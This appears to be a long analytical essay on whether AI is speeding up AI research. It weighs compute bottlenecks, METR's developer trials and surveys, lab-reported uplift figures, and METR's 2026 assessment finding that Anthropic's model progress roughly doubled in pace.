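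Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments rather than computing power itself, and that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those near the size of the largest training runs, which take the same number of chips however good the algorithms are. Davidson responds that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

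Davidson gives most weight to two further points. First, the compute objection holds only if every route to better AI needs large experiments, and some may not. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several ways round this, such as extrapolating better from small experiments or working on approaches that need less compute. Second, he finds the low ceilings on the speed-up implausible. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could stop bad experiments early, design better ones and optimise every part of the system, so he doubts that they would speed up progress less than tenfold.

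He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He estimates a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year on existing hardware.

The argument from ceilings is a judgement, and other informed people judge differently. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers expected experimental compute to be a bottleneck and guessed that abundant AI labour would make progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. If those figures are ceilings and compute and labour have equal weights, ρ is between −1 and −0.23, just outside Davidson's range. His range also depends on equal weights. If compute's weight is two thirds, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 7.6, which he would call implausible, so he would need a ρ nearer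 zero.

Davidson adds that the choice between −0.2 and 0 matters little in the early stages, while AI labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. This is true at the lower end of that range, but at 1,000 times the two values give speeds that differ threefold.

### Where research compute goes

Company accounts are the best evidence on how much AI research depends on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models it never released. The total is based on press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors, and on Epoch's guess that OpenAI had spread its research compute costs over two years.

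Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took about 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is very uncertain. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the computation performed than of the spending.

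These companies clearly think experiments are worth paying for, but that doesn't show how well labour could replace them. An input's share of spending shows its weight, α, at today's mix of inputs, but how that share shifts when the mix changes depends on ρ. Tracking the shares over time would be more informative, because if labour and compute are complements, the share that goes to experiments should rise as AI makes research labour plentiful. Outsiders don't have that data, and they would also need to separate the chips that run AI researchers from the chips that run their experiments.

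The accounts also bear on Whitfill and Wu's assumption. In their data, research compute is a third of training compute, while at OpenAI in 2024 all the compute outside final runs was about nine times the compute in them. Using the wrong ratio would affect their σ only if the true ratio changed over the decade, and nobody knows whether it did.

No leading company has yet had to work with a fixed stock of chips, which is the situation a software explosion assumes. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose to a projected $9 billion or so in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitments for all compute in 2026 at about $50 billion.

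### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Compute could also limit progress if better algorithms help only in large training runs. An earlier estimate was that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains depend on large runs. They took a small modern network, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same quality.

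Most components individually improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes made the network 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, the pre-2017 design. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers couldn't test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, still a factor of about 290 short of 22,000.

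They then trained the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, and the LSTM at a range of sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a low standard of quality and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating both trends to the compute that leading developers used in 2023 gives a gain of about 350 times. A corrected rule for dividing compute between a bigger network and more training text multiplies this by 3.7, a factor that also varies with scale. Smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,400 times, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

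A measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline. For example, if developers train ever larger models with the same modern design, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM trained on equal compute rises by about 63% a year. This gain grows only because the training runs do, and nobody has discovered anything new. Relative to a plain Transformer, the models stay twice as efficient throughout.

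This matters for *r* because training compute would stay fixed during a software explosion. A gain of less than 100-fold over 11 years is at most about 1.5-fold a year, compared with the threefold rate in the usual calculation. Putting 1.5 into Ho and Whitfill's formula lowers *r* from 0.96 to about 0.35, before accounting for a shortage of experiments. The smaller gain also weakens Davidson's argument from the past decade. If much of the measured progress came from larger runs, its steadiness does not show that researchers could do without full-size experiments.

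The study's networks had at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so its figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, which Gundlach and colleagues say could be sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's curve. Hardly anyone has tuned LSTMs at large scale, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, so it misses most of the gains from reasoning models.

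The main objection is that past progress reflects what researchers were trying to do. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this progress favoured large scales, but companies that expect bigger training runs every year have little reason to look for algorithms that suit small ones. With fixed compute, they might have looked for and found different algorithms, as academic laboratories do to some extent. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives two examples from DeepSeek, which had less compute than its American rivals: a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer relates words to one another, and a method for reinforcement learning.

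The NanoGPT speedrun is a better test because it fixes both the target and the chips. Its 20-fold gain in two years is far faster than the progress Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale. The contest began with an unrefined program, so this rate would not last, but it shows that the small-scale history understates what people can achieve when they aim to improve small-scale training.

### Tests that could decide it

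Cunningham and colleagues call the existing evidence on substitution inconclusive and suggest an easy way to add to it: companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help estimate the weights on researchers and compute. Under a Cobb-Douglas formula, a manager who expects twice the researchers to raise progress by 41% implies a compute weight of one half, while one who expects 26% implies two thirds. The survey would provide almost no information about ρ, because the answers expected for values of −0.2 and −0.4 differ by only about 1%.

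The randomised compute budgets that Ho and Whitfill propose could test much larger changes, and Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. In the formula, progress per chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute, so an experimenter can cut a team's compute to a hundredth instead of hiring 100 times as many people. The team would then work at about 10% of its normal speed if ρ is 0, 6% if ρ is −0.2 and 4% if ρ is −0.4. These differences are large enough to detect in principle, but progress that slow would take a long time to measure. A short trial would also probably overstate how much compute limits progress in the long run, because the team wouldn't have had time to adapt to having few chips.

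Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents, since adding agents is cheap. But agents working alone run out of ideas, as METR's speedrun experiment showed. If progress levels off as an experimenter adds agents, the cause could be a shortage of chips or the agents' own limits. Varying the number of chips as well would separate these explanations, because extra chips should help a great deal only if chips are in short supply.

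Scaling experiments test whether small training runs predict large ones, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. A researcher trains rival algorithms at increasing sizes and checks whether the winner at small size keeps its lead. Gundlach and colleagues found that the minor post-2017 improvements they tested gave about the same advantage at every size they tried, so small runs would have been enough to find them. But they also found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The early rule for dividing compute between network size and text was wrong partly because researchers had derived it from small runs.

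Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, likewise reports that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. If that pattern continues, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could find minor improvements very quickly and still miss the kind that has mattered most. Some algorithms may do worse than existing ones in small runs but better in large ones. A series of small experiments would find these only if it showed how the gap changes with the size of the run.

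## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The feedback loop depends on how much research labour better models supply, and a shortage of chips limits what that labour can achieve. Research uplift is the factor by which AI assistance raises the output of a researcher or a whole research organisation. A team that uses AI to do two months' work in one month has an uplift of 2. Nobody can observe the same team in the same month both with and without AI, so every estimate includes a guess about what people would have done without it. Randomised trials rely least on guesswork, and so far they have produced the smallest estimates.

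### Trials with and without AI

In early 2025 METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they intended to do on their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In a February update, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even after doing the work, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. That error of about 40 percentage points is a strong reason to be careful with the self-reports that follow. However, the trial tested only early-2025 models, used by people working on projects they already knew.

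METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones, and collected more than 800 tasks. This time AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. It reduced the new developers' time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20.

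A trial can miss a large time saving if developers leave out even a few of the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI saves no time on seven of them and 90% of the time on the other three. Across all ten, AI cuts the work from 20 hours to 14.6, a saving of 27%. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial will show no saving.

The second trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some developers away. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. In a reanalysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the largest estimated speed-up was 25%, but a reanalysis cannot recover data on tasks that developers never submitted.

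METR is considering shorter trials at higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also decide who uses AI by developer rather than by task, so that each person works either with or without it. Assigning by developer would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of them would refuse to join.

### Estimates of the time saved

Researchers without a control group can estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used this method and estimated time savings of between 1.5 and 13 times for seven METR staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. According to the paper, the true gain in productivity was probably substantially lower.

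Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. A person cannot do that much work in a day, so if the estimates are roughly right, AI must have done some of it. Epoch AI treats the estimates only as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

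An example shows why these are upper bounds. Before AI, a researcher spends a 40-hour week on her main project. With AI, she does the same work in 30 hours and spends the other ten on dashboards and extra checks that would have taken 80 hours by hand. All of that week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so her speed has tripled. But if the dashboards and checks are worth 40% as much to her project as the main work, the value of her output, which is what the takeoff equation requires, has risen only 1.4-fold.

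### What technical workers report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and tried to separate AI's effect on the speed of their work from its effect on the work's value. The questions about value included how long respondents would need without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, and the median for speed was 3x. When asked about value with the same wording for each date, respondents estimated an increase of 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027.

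The reported level may be too high for several reasons. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. About 2% of the people METR approached by email replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

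The highest well-known figure is a fourfold gain in output, the median answer in a poll of about 130 Anthropic staff. Anthropic reported it in the April 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's employees may gain more than others, since METR found that people who use AI heavily report higher uplift. METR also suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about how long their present tasks would take by hand, as in the dashboards example. In the same system card, Anthropic said that AI had brought it "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. These statements are consistent if a large gain in personal output leads to a much smaller gain in research.

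### From faster coding to faster research

The simplest way to convert a coding speedup into a research speedup assumes that research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding takes 40% of the time and becomes ten times faster, the total time falls from 100 units to 64, with 60 for other work and 4 for coding. Research then goes 100/64, or about 1.56, times faster. Even infinitely fast coding would make it only 1.67 times faster, because the other 60 units remain.

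Researchers can depart from the recipe. When code takes less effort to produce, they may run an extra analysis instead of thinking for another day about which analysis to run. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one can replace the other, as it does for labour and chips. The table converts two observations into research uplift at different values of σ. The first is the tenfold speed-up above. The second is that Anthropic's contributors merged (had accepted into a project) about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the second figure implies if coding used to take half of a researcher's time.

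| σ between code and other work | Uplift if coding is 10 times faster (40% of time) | Uplift if code output is 8 times higher (50% of time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed recipe) | 1.56 | impossible |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.91 |

The increase in code output is a better guide to how much AI speeds up research than the increase in coding speed. For a given coding speed-up, the results in the first column range from 1.56 to 4.6. Code output narrows the range because it also depends on how much time people spend coding, which reflects how useful they find extra code. If extra code is of little use (σ of 0.5), researchers move most of their time to other work. Code output can then rise eightfold only if coding becomes about 23 times faster, and the freed time raises research output 2.75-fold. If extra code is very useful (σ of 2), researchers code for most of the day,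 and a speed-up of less than five is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The larger speed-up in the first case nearly offsets the lower usefulness of the extra code. This is partly luck, because the two offset each other most closely when code output rises about 7.4-fold.

An eightfold rise in code is impossible under a fixed recipe, because code can increase only as fast as research does, and research can at most double if half of the work is not coding. Such a rise therefore means that either the recipe is flexible or the new lines of code are worth less than the old ones.

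Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task with AI as without it. If Anthropic's code has become more verbose by a factor of 1.83, near the middle of that range, and AI speeds up simple code more than important code, uplift falls to about 2. Researchers may also be writing code that is of little use, or coding more because it has become more fun. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of 2.5 from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

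Data from outside the laboratories suggest a larger discount. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A relation that turns a 2.8-fold increase in activity into a 1.3-fold increase in releases would turn Anthropic's eightfold increase into about a 1.7-fold one. This estimate is crude, because software projects can delay releases for reasons unrelated to research, and 180% is the top of the study's range. But it is based on a direct comparison of activity with finished products, whereas Kwa has to assume that researchers spend their time well.

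The last step is to convert labour uplift into the pace of research, which also depends on chips. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research equals labour uplift to the power 0.55 times growth in compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.5 gives a pace of about 1.66, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would give a pace of 2.1. Anthropic said it was well short of a doubling, so by this formula its staff had overstated their gain. If the exponents are instead two thirds for compute, as Ho and Whitfill roughly estimated, and one third for labour, a fourfold gain gives a pace of only 1.6, and the two statements are consistent. Anthropic has not published the method behind its judgement that it was well short of a doubling.

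### What the laboratories publish about themselves

Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share is the least informative of the published measures of uplift. If someone spends an hour specifying a program and another hour checking it, when writing it themselves would have taken two hours, the AI share is 100% but the uplift is 1, meaning no speedup. The share also cannot rise above 100%, so it stops changing just when further gains would matter most.

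In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index. It reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The index covers research as well as code, which is an improvement, but the same score could correspond to different amounts of uplift. If people would have done all of that 26% themselves, and Claude now does it without taking any of their time, people do only the remaining 74% and the uplift from this source is 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The true uplift would be lower if supervision takes time or if nobody would have done some of the work otherwise, and higher if Claude also helps with the other 74%.

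Anthropic acknowledges that its own models did the rating. Having people rate a random sample of the same work would show whether the models are too generous and whether their standard drifted between February and August. Even a generous standard would not by itself explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, so Claude's role almost certainly grew a great deal, though it is much less clear how much time that saved.

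OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much work agents do. In "Research acceleration", published in September, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that agents at the company were doing three days of work for each day by a human researcher. But Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

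According to the November update, the median researcher's use of agents reached $2,400 a day in October at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% in a month, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that agents' working time had grown elevenfold, to 5.7 "agent workdays" of eight continuous hours per researcher per day. This figure measures an input, so an agent that runs all night on a bad idea raises it.

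In November OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first model rated High for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet the High threshold, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, defines High as an impact like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That definition concerns how much a model helps researchers, but the listed tests measure the model's own skills. In one, the model has to find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed. In others, it has to write a faster routine for an OpenAI chip or speed up the training of a small language model, as in the NanoGPT contest.

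Mowshowitz calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump. He does not think the tests alone give a great picture, but considers them good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally. A High rating is therefore a judgement that the model has crossed a threshold, not a number that could be used in a growth equation.

### Agents given a whole research project

An agent that could complete research projects alone would make most of these conversions unnecessary. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

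Two papers are a tiny sample, and an author who has already answered a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. Labs have also released stronger models since. But the study tests whether agents can judge what a result means and whether it is worth reporting, which automatically graded benchmarks tend to miss.

Tests of narrower skills give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The models generally beat people who had eight to 40 hours to make a program faster or a model better, but they usually failed at complex debugging.

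The evidence is mixed for the common view that AI can carry out research but lacks the taste to choose it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra that found weaknesses in both taste and execution. According to the iXBT report, OpenAI staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But some who worked on pretraining had developed ideas together with Codex, and one said that an agent had suggested important ones.

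If people must still choose the research questions, and choosing and judging take a fifth of a researcher's time while AI does everything else instantly, then uplift can't exceed 5 under the fixed-recipe calculation, even with no shortage of chips. It could rise further only if AI started to help with the remaining fifth, or if researchers could make up for poor choices by pursuing many more questions.

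### The number the takeoff equation needs

Whether acceleration sustains itself depends partly on how research effort responds to more capable models. Almost all the figures above compare research with AI to research without it, so they measure only the level of uplift. An uplift of 2 could have come from steady gains over several years, or mostly from one jump when coding agents first became usable, in which case the next model might add little.

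Part of OpenAI's November survey comes closest to measuring the right kind of output. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. This expresses AI's value in terms of the other things that research needs. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as productive as a full team without agents, AI multiplies its labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which is within METR's range of 1.4 to 2.

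The two answers together also imply how much agents speed up research as a whole. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, losing 40% of the staff does as much damage as losing 30% of the compute if compute's weight is about 0.59. Either loss then slows research by 19%, so agents make research about 1.23 times as fast. The implied weight is at the bottom of the range that Ho and Whitfill guessed.

This estimate is well below Kwa's, and it has its own weaknesses. The trade is hypothetical, and since the question is about frontier agents, staff may have assumed they would still have older ones. A team might also lose less from a shortage of people or chips over three months than in the long run, since many projects would already be under way. But respondents had to consider their whole team's output, which is much closer to research effort than task speed is.

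METR's survey has a different advantage, because it asked about two dates in the same words. Reported value rose 54%, from 1.3 in March 2025 to 2 in March 2026. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by about 15 points a year, so each point corresponded to roughly 3% more output per person. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration uses higher reported uplift, including Anthropic's fourfold figure, and estimates that output responds more strongly to capability. However, METR's respondents recalled their 2025 figure a year later, and they had spent that year learning to use the tools. Some of the 3% therefore comes from practice and heavier use, which would have raised output even if the models had not improved.

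Budgets give a second way to estimate the same number. Cunningham and colleagues infer from older studies that one extra point on the index is worth about as much as having 15% to 30% more AI researchers of the previous quality. If running AI takes 10% of the research budget, as in the earlier example, one more point would raise research effort by about 1.5% to 3%.

Companies publish almost nothing about that share, but OpenAI's November figures are a start. The top tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day and the next 40% at least $2,400, so average use was at least $3,260 a day per researcher. Calculating the share would also require knowing the number of researchers and what the computing costs OpenAI, which is less than the list price if the company makes a profit on it. Because spending is growing so quickly, the share for October would be out of date within months.

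According to Cunningham and colleagues, the ideal evidence on researchers' productivity would come from a randomised trial of the benefit from extra AI capability. A company could give some teams its newest model and others last year's, with equal budgets for running them. METR lost participants because they refused to work without AI, but in this trial every team would have it. The trial would have to follow whole teams for months, because the time saved on individual tasks does not show whether a shortage of chips delayed the team's next experiment.

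## METR's 2026 assessment of acceleration inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether its models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI. They compared the company with its own past because Anthropic has not published a trial in which some of its teams use the newest model and others use last year's. METR published its conclusions on 5 November. The assessment is the most direct attempt so far to use measurement to answer a question about takeoff, but Anthropic kept most of the best evidence secret.

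### What METR saw

Four researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). According to METR's report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, Anthropic gave them measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the amount of compute used for each, and its forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed staff and read the company's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. Benchmark scores covered three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

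In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material.

METR had reason to expect no large acceleration. Compute was growing at its old rate and ideas were getting harder to find, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably fast to speed up overall progress much.

### A bend in October 2025

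METR's main conclusion is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the staff on the project reached this view after seeing all the evidence, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year brings about 23 months of progress at the old pace. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models.

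METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks, and with particular models left out. According to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a podcast about AI risk, almost every version gave a figure of about two. These checks protect against one odd model or benchmark, but not something unusual about the year as a whole.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the year was unusual because Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he estimates from the scores that progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before. On the simplest arithmetic, a year at that pace would account for about 17 of the year's 23 months of progress, and the jump for the other six.

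Ord could be right even though METR found that training compute had not started growing faster. Compute can follow a steady trend over several years and still grow in steps, because a company trains one very large model and then several smaller ones. A one-year window that contains such a step will show a steeper line. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7, from a line of smaller models, fell on the pre-Mythos trend, which fits Ord's explanation.

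Mowshowitz argues that once the unreleased models are on the graph, the record can't be described as a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate. Ord's estimate of 1.4 times the earlier rate is still an acceleration, so he and METR disagree mainly about its size. Another year of data would help settle this. If the trend is 1.9 times as steep, the next year should bring another 23 months of progress. If Ord is right, it should bring about 17, unless Anthropic makes another jump in model size.

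The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

### How METR reached 80 per cent

METR estimated that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but warned that the number is very uncertain. The estimate relied heavily on ruling out other causes.

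Training compute was the easiest explanation to rule out. A capability index rises at a steady rate when compute grows by the same factor every year, so compute could have caused the bend only if it had started growing by a larger factor. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR had the figures for each kind of training and was "confident" that this had not caused the acceleration. That conclusion doesn't cover experimental compute, a separate input whose faster growth could also speed up research without any help from AI.

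A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours argues that they cannot explain why it has lasted. A breakthrough or a new dataset raises scores once, after which they improve at the old rate, whereas AI assistance is available every month and improves with each model. This argument is weaker than the one about compute, because two or three unrelated gains in a row could look like a lasting change over a single year. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

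The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. That timing is weaker evidence that Claude caused the acceleration if other changes at that time caused much of it.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas. One said the company was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

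A doubled pace would still require a large gain in research labour. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI assistance speeds up research but does not directly give Anthropic more chips or data. Suppose half of the yearly rise in capability used to come from bigger training runs and half from better algorithms. If the contribution from training runs stays the same, overall progress doubles only when algorithms improve three times as fast. That takes about 7.4 times as much research labour in Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, and 27 times as much with an exponent of one third.

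Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, about ten, falls between these figures, but it depends heavily on the size of the acceleration. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as Ord thinks, algorithms need to improve 1.8 times as fast, and the same two exponents give gains in labour of about 2.9 and 5.8.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Staff said AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. So if METR is right about the cause, the pace roughly doubled while people still ran the research.

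### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate and the analysis of bottlenecks. They also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story published by Scripps News. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

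Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the exact causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and disclosing them would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

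Publishing all the evidence might not settle the argument. METR says that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Members of METR's team disagreed with each other about some of it.

The finding about bottlenecks is especially hard for outsiders to assess. METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experimental compute and data, and saw no sign of one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But METR is not confident in this result, and its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Because Anthropic's use of compute is growing, the finding also does not show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

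Anthropic also chose who would examine it. It invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, though McCandlish says the process began earlier in the year and that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it depends on AI companies for access, and they also let it use their models for its research. Mother Jones reports that critics question whether an organisation that depends on Anthropic's cooperation can be a check on it. In October, before METR had finished, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that gives six METR employees access roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes.

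It is not obvious which answer Anthropic would have wanted, since faster progress might please investors but might also bring regulation. METR's conclusion went further than anything Anthropic had then said in public, and METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration. It is therefore unlikely that either side simply reached the conclusion it wanted or expected. But outsiders cannot judge from this whether METR weighed the hidden evidence correctly. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs far more concrete evidence.

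### One company and checkable tasks

If AI assistance roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, it should also have sped up other companies that use AI heavily. Epoch AI's public index does not show this. The speed-up Epoch found came in April 2024, just after METR's baseline period began, and the best score from any company has risen at a nearly steady rate since.

Both records could be right if Anthropic was catching up. Suppose the best score in the industry rises 15 points every year, and Anthropic's rose 10 points a year until October 2025 and 19 a year afterwards. Anthropic's progress became 1.9 times as fast, but the industry's line stays straight until Anthropic overtakes the leader. Catching up can be quick even without AI, because copying an idea is easier than coming up with one, as METR found in the NanoGPT contest.

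The speed-up looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with those of other companies. METR says this could mean that Anthropic was catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. METR also says it may have overestimated the acceleration because the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. If the right baseline were 25% higher, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

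Two facts count against catch-up as the full explanation. Anthropic's three unreleased models score higher than any public model, though its rivals may also have better models in private. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result when he tried to check it with public data, but he says he came away convinced.

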